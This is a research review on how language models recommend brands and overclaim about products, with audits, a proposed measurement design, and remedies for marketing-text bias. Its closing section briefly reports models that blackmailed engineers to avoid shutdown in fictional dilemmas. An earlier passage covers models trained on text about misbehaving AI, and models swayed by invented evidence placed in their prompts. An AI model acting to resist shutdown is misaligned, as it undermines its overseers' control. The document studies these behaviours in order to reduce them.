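Two audits published in 2026 tested models' preferences between brands. The first, *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues), used questions like those a shopper might ask. A language model wrote 2,070 questions on ten topics from the viewpoint of nine kinds of customer, such as people on a budget or people who care about the environment. In March 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 these questions and recorded the first five recommendations in each answer.

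Each model named one brand most often on every topic, and that brand appeared in 70 to 76 percent of its answers on average, whatever the customer wanted. For all three models, the most common brand was Tesla for electric cars, in about 90 percent of answers, and Samsung for smartphones, in 91 to 100 percent. GPT-4o included Nike in 86 percent of its answers about running shoes. This fits Parikh's finding that models list the market leader but often pick something else when they have to choose one.

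The models also recommended American brands more often than others on most topics. For running shoes, American brands appeared about three to five times as often as European ones, although the ten best-selling brands included four American and three European companies. For smartphones, however, the models did not favor American brands over Asian ones.

Rienecker and colleagues compared the models' recommendations with sales figures and rankings, which don't show whether a product is good. The researchers worked in Sweden but asked their questions in English, so the models may have answered as if the customer were American. That would explain why the models recommended Verizon and T-Mobile for phone service.

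Other studies also lack a measure of how good the products are. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) compared models' recommendations with products that people had mentioned on Reddit, but a mention isn't an endorsement, and the study had no independent judgments of whether the advice was good.

In *Brand Recall and Category Accuracy in Language Models*, Moore (2026), who works at the marketing firm Discovered Labs, tested what Gemma 4 12B had learned about 1,000 brands of business software. For 921 of them, Moore compared customer ratings with how positive the model's internal representation of the brand was, and found practically no correlation (0.03).

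This near-zero correlation is what one would expect if the model had learned about these brands from marketing text, which praises good and bad software alike. But the correlation would also be near zero if sentiment was measured poorly or if ratings barely differed between brands. The model may also have known too little about many of the brands. When Moore asked about categories of software, the model named only 51 percent of them.

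#### A famous name against invented evidence

In the second audit, *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested how much a famous brand name affects a model's recommendations. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten products had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

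A small difference in quality was enough to overturn this preference. When the models compared the real brand with one invented brand, a rating advantage of about 0.075 stars gave the invented brand an even chance of being chosen. The models therefore used the name mainly to break ties, as many shoppers would. Claude's preference for the real brand was the hardest to overturn. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage tested, Claude chose it 22 percent of the time and GPT-4o mini chose it 92 percent of the time.

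Chu and Hou then kept the products identical and added sales language to one invented brand's description. Without that language, the invented brand beat the real one about 4 percent of the time. The table shows how often it won with the language added.

| Added language | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented clinical evidence or expert endorsement | 55% | 69% | 99% |
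| Customer testimonials | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Claims of limited supply | 0% | 32% | 1% |

Pressure to buy quickly mostly did not affect the models' choices, but what looked like evidence did. Overall, the invented evidence had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars. Stronger versions had a larger effect on GPT-4o mini but backfired with Claude, which then chose the invented brand only 9 percent of the time.

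A real clinical trial would be a good reason to prefer one of two otherwise identical products, and the models had no way to check whether the trial existed. Their mistake was to accept a seller's claim without proof, much as models took spun abstracts at face value. Because the claim was in the prompt, the result doesn't show what the models learned from marketing text in training.

The invented evidence stopped working when all the invented brands used it. When one brand on the list of ten used it, the models recommended the real brand 20 percent of the time. When all nine invented brands made similar claims, the models went back to recommending the real brand 94 percent of the time.

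## How to measure whether marketing text causes overclaiming

Researchers could check whether chatbots overclaim about products by comparing their answers with independent test results. To check whether marketing text is the cause, they would have to train otherwise identical models on different versions of that text. Similar experiments on other kinds of text have taken up to about 20,000 GPU-hours per model, so this one would be expensive but feasible.

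A full study could take five steps. Researchers have already used most of the methods to study other questions.

| Step | What researchers would do | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test set | List products with dated independent results | Separate comparisons of vendors' claims with independent tests |
| 2. Scoring | Compare models' answers with those results | Signed errors for salaries; a ratio for sponsored studies |
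| 3. Name swap | Change only the brand or the word "AI" | Swaps of job titles and news outlets |
| 4. Dose test | Check whether errors grow with the marketing share | Labels for finding marketing text, but no such test |
| 5. Matched ablation | Train models on different versions of the marketing text | Ablations of other kinds of text |

### Step 1: Products with dated independent results

For each product, the test set would record the independently measured figure, the date and conditions of the test, the version tested, and what the vendor advertised at the time. It could include Workado's detector, Epic's sepsis alarm and the legal research tools.

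Testing a model only on famous failures would give a misleading result, however. Suppose a model has no information about individual AI detectors and answers "75 percent" for all of them, which happens to be the true average. It overestimates a detector that scored 53 percent by 22 points and underestimates one that scored 90 percent by 15. If the test set contains only detectors that made the news for poor results, this model will seem biased although it isn't. Researchers should therefore include every product an independent tester covered in a category, and settle the list and the questions before they see any answers.

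Products that do better than their vendors claim are especially useful for distinguishing a model that has absorbed marketing from one that overestimates all technology. For most products, both models should overestimate performance. But a vendor may understate performance by quoting a cautious figure or forgetting to update a page after improving the product. If the vendor advertises 80 percent and an independent test finds 88, the model that has absorbed the marketing should answer about 80, an error of −8, while the model that overestimates all technology should answer more than 88.

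Researchers can also compare a model's answers about products whose results came out before its training data ended with its answers about products whose results came out later. The model may have read the earlier results but can't have read the later ones, so its answers about the second group show what it inferred from earlier text, much of which came from sellers.

### Step 2: Scoring the answers

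The simplest score is the mean signed error. The figures in this example are invented.

| Detector | Advertised | Measured | Model's answer | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 53% | 90% | +37 |
| B | 95% | 80% | 88% | +8 |
| C | 90% | 89% | 90% | +1 |
| D | 80% | 88% | 82% | −6 |

The mean error is +10 points, but only +1 without detector A, so researchers should publish the individual errors too. Every error in this example, including the negative one, is in the direction of the advertised figure, as expected if the model learned from marketing text. Researchers should count refusals to give a figure separately, because otherwise it is hard to compare a model that answers only when it has seen an advertisement with one that always guesses.

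Many answers contain no figure at all, such as "It's a reliable choice for most schools." For these, researchers can adapt the ratio that Cochrane used for sponsored studies:

favourable-verdict ratio = share of products the model judges favourably / share that independent evaluators judge favourably.

A ratio above 1 means that the model's verdicts are more favourable than the evaluators'. Both sets of verdicts concern the same products, so a high ratio can't be explained by sponsors choosing better products to study, though it might be in medicine.

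#### A worked example

In another invented example, independent evaluators judge 100 of 200 products favourably and a model judges 150 of the 200 favourably. The ratio of the model's rate to the evaluators' is 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5. To calculate the uncertainty in this ratio, researchers need to know how often the model and the evaluators agreed.

| | Evaluators favourable | Evaluators unfavourable | Total |
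|---|---|---|---|
| Model favourable | a = 90 | b = 60 | 150 |
| Model unfavourable | c = 10 | d = 40 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√[(b + c) / ((a + b)(a + c))] = √[70 / (150 × 100)] ≈ 0.068.

The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from 1.5 × e^(−1.96 × 0.068) to 1.5 × e^(1.96 × 0.068), or from 1.31 to 1.71. A formula for two unrelated groups of products would give 1.28 to 1.76. The paired interval is narrower because the model's judgments of which products are good tend to match the evaluators'.

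Researchers should publish the whole table, not just a p-value. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* notes that p-values for paired yes-or-no data usually come from a test of the difference between the two rates, so they don't directly give an interval for the ratio. Researchers who prefer to report the difference, here 25 percentage points, could use the Tango score interval, which was among the best methods in the simulations in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*.

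Asking about 200 products in five different ways gives 1,000 answers, but they still cover only 200 products. Trabelsi and colleagues wrote five versions of each question in their recommendation experiment. To account for this, they kept all five versions together when they estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of their data.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the ratio. If the model judges 200 products, wrongly praising 50 and wrongly criticising another 50, the ratio is 1 even though half of its verdicts are wrong. The ratio depends on what counts as favourable, so researchers need to define that in advance and apply the same definition to the evaluators' reports.

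#### Correct answers that mislead

A short checklist can catch answers that are true but misleading, such as an accuracy figure given without the caveat that it applies only to academic essays. The one proposed below is based on the kinds of spin researchers have found in medical papers and on the gaps between vendors' claims and independent tests.

- Does the answer give the main result, or only a more favourable secondary one?
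- Does it say what kind of text, patients or tasks the result applies to?
- Does it say who ran the test?
- Does it compare the product with what the user would otherwise choose?
- Does it mention the most serious known weakness?
- Does it treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two products are equally good?

Two people could score each answer without knowing which model wrote it. They should also score summaries of the same length written by independent evaluators, because no short answer can cover every item. The useful measure is the number of items the model fails minus the number the evaluators fail.

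Promotional tone needs a separate score. *Hype or not?* asked language models five times whether an adjective was promotional and took the majority answer, because a model may give different answers to the same prompt. It also had people label sentences without guidelines, to find out what readers consider promotional.

### Step 3: The name swap

In a name swap, researchers keep the evidence the same and change only the product's name. For example, a prompt could describe a trial in which a program caught 70 of 100 AI-written essays, then ask how many it would catch at another school. Half of the prompts would call the program "an AI detector" and the other half "a statistical detector." Researchers could compare a famous brand with an invented one in the same way.

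The job-title experiment by Trabelsi and colleagues is a good example for product tests to follow. They paired each title with each set of job details, so neither title could benefit from appearing only with the better-paid job. Product tests should likewise pair each name with each set of results.

They also explain that such a swap proves the title changed the model's salary estimate but can't show which estimate was wrong, because nobody knows what the job would have paid under the other title. Likewise, if the word "AI" raises the model's estimate for the detector from 68 essays to 74, either number could be right, since AI methods may really work better in a new school.

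A name swap also can't show whether the association came from marketing text. Repeating the swap on the models from step 5 is more informative, because those models differ only in the marketing text they were trained on.

### Step 4: The dose test

If marketing text causes overclaiming, models should overclaim more about products for which marketing makes up a larger share of the training text. To test this, researchers need a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3, so that they can find the documents about each product and work out who wrote them.

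Labelling those documents takes little compute. The largest labelling model from Idahl and colleagues can process a million documents in about 10 hours on one H100, a common data-centre GPU. A million documents would cover 200 products with 5,000 pages each. Checking who published a sample of the pages would take more human work.

The researchers could then fit a regression:

eᵢ = β₀ + β₁vᵢ + β₂ log(nᵢ) + β₃tᵢ + β₄qᵢ + error.

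For product i, e is the model's signed error, v the marketing share, n the number of documents that mention the product, t its age and q its independently measured quality. The coefficient of interest is β₁. If it is 10, the model's error is 10 points higher for a product with only marketing text than for one with no marketing text but the same document count, age and quality.

Each of the other variables could create a false result if researchers left it out:

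- Popularity affects how much a model knows. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) cites research showing that models recall things roughly in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Sales figures may not capture this well. Pal and Feng (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, found that the prominence of brands in six models' recommendations had little to do with conventional popularity and more to do with search interest and online conversation.
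- Age matters because new products tend to have a high marketing share, and models also know less about them.
- Quality matters because of models that guess. The model that answers "75 percent" for every detector overestimates the bad ones. If bad detectors also have more marketing text, its errors will rise with the marketing share although it learned nothing from any page. Comparing detectors of equal quality removes this pattern.

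Error may not rise in a straight line with marketing share. If marketing pages count a quarter as much as independent ones in the earlier formula for the skew, raising the marketing share from 5 to 50 percent adds less than 4 points of error, while raising it from 50 to 95 percent adds 12.5. A study with few products above 50 percent could therefore miss most of the effect.

A more precise test would replace v with v × (advertised figure − measured figure). Marketing text with an accurate figure shouldn't inflate a model's estimate, however much of it there is, and text with a figure that is too low should reduce the estimate.

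Even this version only shows a correlation. A company that publishes a lot of sales copy may also get more enthusiastic press coverage, and it would take an experiment to rule out that coverage as the cause of the model's overclaiming.

### Step 5: The matched ablation

In the decisive experiment, researchers would train several models on data that differs only in the marketing text about the test products, and they could use four versions of that text.

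| Version | Marketing pages about the test products |
|---|---|
| Kept | Unchanged |
| Removed | Replaced by web pages on other subjects |
| Neutral | Rewritten to describe the same products without praise or performance claims |
| Corrected | Unchanged, except that the measured figure replaces the advertised one |

All models would start from the same random weights and train on the same number of tokens. Researchers would also vary the share of marketing pages they rewrite, for instance a quarter, half or all of them. If the advertised figures cause the overclaiming, it should shrink as the share of neutral or corrected pages grows. If the model trained on corrected pages overclaims as much as the one trained on the originals, the enthusiastic wording is a more likely cause than the figures.

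The original marketing pages for some products should stay in every version of the training data. If the models' answers about those products change too, the models have learned something about the whole category.

#### Why removing the text isn't enough

Suppose tests found that a detector is 53 percent accurate. The model trained on the original pages estimates 90 percent, and the model trained without those pages estimates 75. The second model may be less biased, or it may have learned less about the detector and be defaulting to the average for all detectors. Either could explain the 15-point reduction in error.

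The neutral version separates these explanations because the detector still appears just as often in the training data. Researchers can check this by testing each model on who makes the detector and what it does. If the "kept" and "neutral" models answer these questions equally well but give different figures for the detector's accuracy, lost knowledge can't explain the difference.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, ran into related problems when they edited the training data of two Olmo 2 models and repeated part of the pretraining. To stop a model from learning that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they replaced documents that mentioned both Paris and France. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a simple guessing rule. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned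 either name, which was 17 to 44 percent of the documents in that part of training. They warn that removing many documents changes word frequencies and the subjects the data covers.

Smaller edits can work. When Nadkarni and colleagues swapped "he" and "she" in documents that mentioned certain professions, the models' gender bias decreased. The "corrected" version of the marketing pages is the same kind of edit, since it changes only a number on the page.

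Removing one product's pages can also change a model's answers about rival products. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that got the capital of the Czech Republic wrong. When the researchers removed text about Warsaw, the model answered "Prague", because Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

The amount of marketing text may also affect a model's general ability. Myntti and colleagues trained a model only on advertisements and commercial sites, and it averaged 39 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 46 percent for a model trained on the natural mix of web text. That is an extreme case, but researchers should report benchmark scores for every version, because a weaker model may make larger errors about everything.

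#### The closest published experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Alignment Pretraining* to study whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes models behave badly. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed text about AI, about 9 percent of the data, and replaced it with repeated pages from the rest. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus AI-written documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AI systems in these documents behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

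The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often they chose the bad one before post-training. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of scenarios but not the second.

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
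| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples changed the models' choices much more than removing text did. An experiment that only removed marketing text might therefore underestimate how much adding other text about the same products could change a model's answers.

All four models then went through the same post-training, and one result reversed. The model trained on text about bad AI behaviour now chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The effect of marketing text could also change during post-training, so researchers need to test every version both before and after it. Post-training can also increase bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that its measure of total bias in Olmo 3 7B rose from 36 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 46 percent after preference optimization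 and 52 percent after reinforcement learning. Researchers who tested only the final model could wrongly attribute this later bias to pretraining.

#### Scale and cost

Published ablations differ greatly in size.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Training tokens per model | Computing time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | About 550 billion | About 20,000 H100 hours |
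| Myntti and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 10,752 GPU hours |
| Wettig and colleagues, main tests | 1 billion | 29 billion | Not given |
| Wettig and colleagues, small tests | 50 million | 1 billion | Not given |

Myntti and colleagues trained 19 models, and Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models for each way of sorting the web. Both teams measured benchmark performance but not what the models claimed about products.

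A small marketing study might compare the original pages with the "removed" and "neutral" versions at two doses each, which makes five models. Training each model three times at the scale used by Tice and colleagues would take 15 runs of 20,000 H100 hours each, or 300,000 hours in total. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $600,000.

The repeats matter because training is partly random. When Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same stretch of training on the same data in the same order, they still got different results, which they attribute to splitting the work across many GPUs. They therefore ran each condition three to five times. Tice's team could run each condition only once, so small differences between their models may be due to chance.

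Three changes could lower the cost:

- Researchers could restart from a saved copy of an open model and retrain only part of the way, as Nadkarni's team did.
- They could edit only the text used near the end of training. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect by adding documents in the last tenth. However, text that comes late tends to influence a model more, so this could exaggerate the effect of ordinary marketing.
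- They could assign products at random to the four versions within a single training run. One model would then provide hundreds of comparisons between products, although it couldn't reveal an effect on the whole category.

Smaller models would save even more, but they may not learn enough about the products. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on about 5 billion tokens and tested them on facts whose two parts appeared together in the training text at least ten times. The models answered only about a fifth of these correctly under all three wordings. If a model has never learned the advertised figure, removing that figure from the training text will have no effect, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that marketing text is harmless. A small study would need to include the product pages more often than they appear on the web.

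### Tracing an answer to its documents

Data attribution tries to identify the training documents behind an answer without training a new model. One method, influence functions, estimates how an answer would change if a document had been missing from the training data. For a document d and an answer a, the score is

influence = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d).

g(d) describes how the model's parameters would have to change to predict the document better, and g(a) describes the same for the answer. If the two changes are similar, training on the document probably made the answer more likely. H adjusts for how strongly the model's loss responds to different changes. It is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

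Sindlinger and colleagues tested three such approximations. They trained models with and without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, and kept only the facts that a model learned when those sentences were present. They then ranked the training sentences by influence. At best, 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. In one test on Wikipedia text, 66 percent mentioned only one part, such as Paris without France. For a question about an AI detector, the top results might be pages that name the detector without giving its accuracy. The models were small, and the team trained each only once.

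Influence scores can understate the effect of repeated claims. If a thousand pages say that a detector is 98 percent accurate, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score even though together they determine the model's answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly predicted what happened when researchers removed documents or changed their weight. The scores are also hard to check. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), the usual test is to retrain a model without one document, but the result is noisy because training is random.

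*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes another tool, also called OLMoTrace, which searches for exact wording. It takes an answer from an Olmo model and looks for the same word sequences in the model's full training data, about 3.2 billion documents. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each, usually within about five seconds. If an Olmo model wrote that a detector "takes the guesswork out of grading", a researcher could check whether the training data includes a page from the vendor's website with that phrase.

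A match doesn't prove that the page caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn, because the model could have learned the phrase elsewhere. OLMoTrace can also miss the real source if the model has reworded it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code made the tool much worse at finding the original. Sellers' claims often appear in many wordings, so the tool could miss their sources too.

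Researchers who use attribution also need to measure overclaiming itself, not just how well a model predicts marketing text. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used attribution to study the influence of animal-welfare advocacy on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned models to confirm the result. A model trained on the advocacy text was 32 percent better at predicting text about animal welfare than one trained on other text. But a model can predict a text well without being more likely to express the views in it. Similarly, a model trained on product pages will predict product pages better even if its answers about the products are accurate.

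Attribution is therefore most useful for choosing which pages to edit in step 5. Retraining on the edited pages then shows whether they mattered.

### What could make the results misleading

#### Judges that share the bias

A study with thousands of answers would probably use a language model to label which are favourable. If that model was also trained on marketing text, it may rate an inflated claim as normal. Comparing its labels with a second model's may not reveal the problem, because both models may make the same mistakes. Idahl and colleagues warn of this about their own labels.

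Numerical answers avoid the problem because software can subtract the measured figure from the model's answer, with no need for a judge. For other answers, people should label a random sample without seeing the model's label. Researchers can also check whether one model distorts the result. Trabelsi and colleagues had used one of their 11 test models to sort job titles into AI and non-AI, so they repeated the analysis without that model. The salary gap rose only slightly, from 7.5 to 7.7 percentage points.

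#### Results that go out of date

A correct answer can look like overclaiming if the independent test is old. For example, if a detector scored 53 percent in 2025 and the current version scores 80, a model that gives the current figure would appear to overclaim by 27 points. Questions should name the version and date, as in "How accurate was this detector in April 2025?" Researchers should also report errors separately for recent and older tests. If the overclaiming appears only with older tests, product improvements are a likely explanation.

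#### Short questions

Most of these tests use short questions with short answers, while real users describe their situation, ask follow-up questions and often get answers based on a web search. The test method can also greatly affect the results. For example, Parikh got different results from the probabilities of brand names than from the brands that a model wrote. Such mismatches are a known problem in post-trained models.

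Researchers should have models write full answers to real users' questions, and ask each question many times. Pal and Feng recommend repeated sampling because a model can name different brands each time it is asked the same question.

This is harder in the ablation, where the models have to be small enough to train several times. Tice and colleagues used questions with two possible answers partly because their models couldn't handle long, realistic tasks. One compromise is to ask the small models and the leading chatbots the same short questions, then give the chatbots realistic conversations as well. If a chatbot's short answers don't predict its answers in conversation, the results from the small models probably don't either.

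## Ways to reduce the bias, and what each costs

Developers could remove marketing text, label it, rewrite it, balance it with independent tests, or train models to discount its claims. No published study appears to have tested whether any of these makes models overclaim less about products. Experiments on related problems suggest deleting the text is not the best option. Product pages are often the only source of prices and specifications, and a model trained on little of an unwanted kind of text can be worse at recognising it. If overdone, any of these remedies can also make a model underrate products that work as advertised.

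### Removing marketing text

The simplest remedy is to drop every page that a classifier labels as marketing. Quality filters already remove many of these pages as a side effect, but removing the rest might make the model less capable.

The best evidence comes from Myntti and colleagues, who trained most of their models on a single register each and tested them on standard benchmarks of science, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. The table shows some of the results.

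| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best mixture (instructions, descriptions and opinion) | 47.5% |
| All registers in their natural proportions | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion, including reviews | 44.7% |
| Instructions | 44.7% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated text | 37.4% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

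Advertising produced one of the weakest models. On a set of difficult science questions, it did worse than random guessing.

None of the models was trained with only the advertising removed. The five mixtures tested all beat the natural mix, but they left out lyrics and machine-translated text as well as advertising. A developer could probably remove most advertising without lowering these scores. However, the benchmarks have no questions about products, so they can't measure whether a model overclaims less or how much product knowledge it loses.

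Choosing text by benchmark scores could also preserve some marketing. Adding the opinion register to a mixture of instructions and descriptions raised accuracy from 46.6 to 47.5 percent, and that register includes reviews that earn a commission.

Idahl and colleagues created their commercial-bias label partly so that developers could filter out text that might make models less objective. They haven't yet tested whether filtering with any of their labels improves a model. Labelling is affordable, and would cost roughly $65,000 for the 3.15 billion crawled documents in Olmo 3's final mix. This estimate assumes about 32,000 hours on H100 GPUs, based on the speed they measured, at $2 an hour.

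The larger drawback is that the model no longer learns the information on those pages. Suppose the teacher asks which AI detectors cost less than $10 a month and work with the school's software. The answer is mostly on sellers' pages, and a small company's own website may be the only place that mentions its detector. A model trained without those pages would tend to recommend the famous detectors that newspapers have written about, even if a cheaper one suited the school better.

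Removing marketing text may also make a model worse at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained without toxic text, such as insults and slurs, wrote less of it but were also worse at identifying it. If the same holds for marketing, a model that has seen few sales pages could be easier to mislead when a web search puts one in its prompt. The paper also found that filtering for general quality made models worse at identifying toxic text and more likely to write it. Developers therefore can't assume that a quality filter makes a model less promotional just because it removes product pages.

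A milder version of this remedy is to keep all the marketing pages but train on them less often, although this changes little for a product that only its seller has written about. A developer could also delete the performance claims from each page and keep the prices and specifications. Myntti and colleagues cite research in which a language model classified training documents line by line, so the technique exists. The classifier would have to distinguish "98 percent accurate" from "supports 98 languages", and this filtering would also delete true performance claims.

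### Keeping the text and labelling its source

A developer could keep marketing text in the data and tell the model where each page comes from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90 percent of pretraining. They left the addresses out of the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the benchmark average of one trained normally on 240 billion. Crawled pages already come with their addresses, so the method added almost no computation to training.

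After training, the researchers could also influence the model's answers by putting a web address in front of a question. The model answered 60.9 percent of a set of commonsense questions correctly with the address of a trivia website, but only 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

This could help with product claims. In the earlier example, a model that assigned a 70 percent chance to the question coming from a sales page gave the vendor's figure with a probability of 0.7. If the address of an independent testing organisation lowered that chance to 10 percent, the model would give the vendor's figure with a probability of only 0.1.

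However, the model can give a tester's figure only if it has learned one. For a product nobody has tested, it would have to apply what it has learned about sellers and testers in general.

Web addresses may also be the wrong label for this purpose. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the benchmark average stayed the same. The model apparently benefited from labels that indicated which pages came from the same site, even if they didn't indicate who ran it. That may be enough for a model to learn that a particular large company exaggerates, but a new company's site has no history to learn from. A label such as "the publisher sells this product" would apply to both, but somebody would have to work out which pages should get it.

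Gao and colleagues measured general ability and toxicity, so we don't know whether labels would make a model's product claims more accurate. They also didn't study how labelling interacts with post-training.

#### What toxic data suggests

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a method from earlier research for labeling toxic text. Each training text began with a sentence saying whether it was toxic, and each test prompt began with the non-toxic label. On one test, the model trained this way had a toxicity score of 19 out of 100, compared with 41 for a model trained on clean text without labels. On a second test, the scores were 30 and 31.

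In the main experiment, which used no labels, the researchers trained billion-parameter models on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan text, up to a quarter of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows scores on the first test, where lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
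| None | 41 | 50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 |
| Preference optimization | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 |

Steering means adjusting the model's internal activity while it writes, here to make its output less toxic. The model that had seen toxic text was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment.

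The researchers think this happens because a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less effect on everything else. Strong steering still made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit of toxic data began to shrink when it made up more than 10 percent of the total.

Li and colleagues leave other unwanted traits to future research. Their result might carry over to promotional tone, because a model can recognise promotion, like insults, from the wording. It is less likely to carry over to inflated figures, because a sentence such as "The detector classifies 98 percent of texts correctly" reads the same whether it is true or false. Suppressing promotional language would therefore not remove an inflated figure.

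The experiment started with clean text that contained very little toxic material, whereas ordinary pretraining data already contains plenty of marketing. The result is therefore a reason to keep some marketing text, but hardly a reason to add more.

### Adding independent test results

A developer could also keep the marketing text and add more text from people who tested the products. In the experiment on AI behaviour described earlier, adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing the existing text about AI.

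Repeating existing independent pages would cost very little. In the earlier example of 80 marketing pages and 20 accurate independent ones, the average error was 16 points. If the developer includes each independent page seven times, as the Olmo 3 team did with its best pages, the 20 pages count as 140 and the error falls to about 7 points.

The developer would first have to find the independent pages, which takes more than a quality score. Some evaluations look independent although the seller paid for them, and a company that knew about the repetition would have good reason to commission more. Regulators' notices and public databases of evaluations are safer places to start.

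If nobody has tested a product, there are no test results to repeat in the training data, so somebody has to pay for a test. Running a test like the hand-graded one of legal research tools for every new version of every product would be very expensive. Each added page should state which version was tested and when, because old results can make a model underclaim.

### Rewriting sales pages

A language model could also rewrite each sales page as a neutral statement of who claims what. For example, "Unmatched 98% accuracy. Try it free!" could become "The company says its detector is 98 percent accurate. Its page doesn't cite an independent test." The rewrite would keep the product's name, price and specifications.

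Developers already rewrite training text on a large scale for other reasons. Idahl and colleagues cite a project called BeyondWeb, which reported training 7.7 times faster with systematically rephrased documents. That result doesn't show how rephrasing affects product claims.

The computing cost looks manageable. Product pages and similar formats might make up about 230 billion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data, by the rough estimate given earlier. Rewriting all of this text at its original length would take about 16,000 GPU-hours, or $33,000 at $2 an hour, if each GPU generated 3,900 tokens a second. Idahl's team measured that rate for their largest model while it was labelling documents. A larger, more accurate model would cost more.

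The main doubt is whether adding "the company says" would have any effect. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, changing the source of a claim made little difference to how well a model absorbed it, and there is slight evidence that models can absorb a claim even from a denial. A model might therefore learn the 98 percent figure as well from a calmer, rewritten page as from the original.

If a measured figure exists, adding it to the page should work better. If not, the developer could leave out the advertised figure, but then a teacher couldn't learn from the model what the company claims.

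Rewriting also introduces errors, such as the changes of tone models made when summarising product reviews. If one model rewrote every sales page on the web, any consistent mistake it made would affect every product. A developer should keep the originals and have people compare a sample of them with the new versions.

### Training assistants to weigh evidence

Developers can also address the problem after pretraining, and some have published rules that bear on it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. One of the new version's five core values is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

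Some of the rules concern the developers' commercial interests. In March 2026, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) committed the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue, and to never using ChatGPT's hidden instructions to compromise objectivity. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which plays a central part in training Anthropic's models, asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has and to assess Anthropic's products as candidly as anyone else's.

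These rules are useful but address only part of the problem. Honesty rules are meant to keep what a model tells the user consistent with what it has learned. If pretraining has taught the model that a detector is 98 percent accurate when the true figure is 53 percent, the model can repeat the 98 percent figure without breaking those rules. A rule against favouring the developer's own products also does not correct claims the model learned from other companies' sales pages.

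A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In Parikh's tests, Anthropic's models recommended Claude far more often than other developers' models did. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with complete neutrality, though recommending Claude isn't necessarily a false claim.

Rules are most useful when they help with difficult cases, such as a product with an impressive advertised figure and no independent test. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that many of the new examples in the October version have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do when those reasons conflict.

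#### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

Training a model on questions about AI detectors could stop it from repeating sellers' figures for them, but it might still repeat sellers' figures for medical scanners. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's research on ethical behaviour, suggests a way to make the training carry over. It studied models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models directly on similar cases improved their scores on the dilemmas but not on separate audits.

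Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked better. It reduced the model's misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training advice concerned situations quite different from those in the test. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

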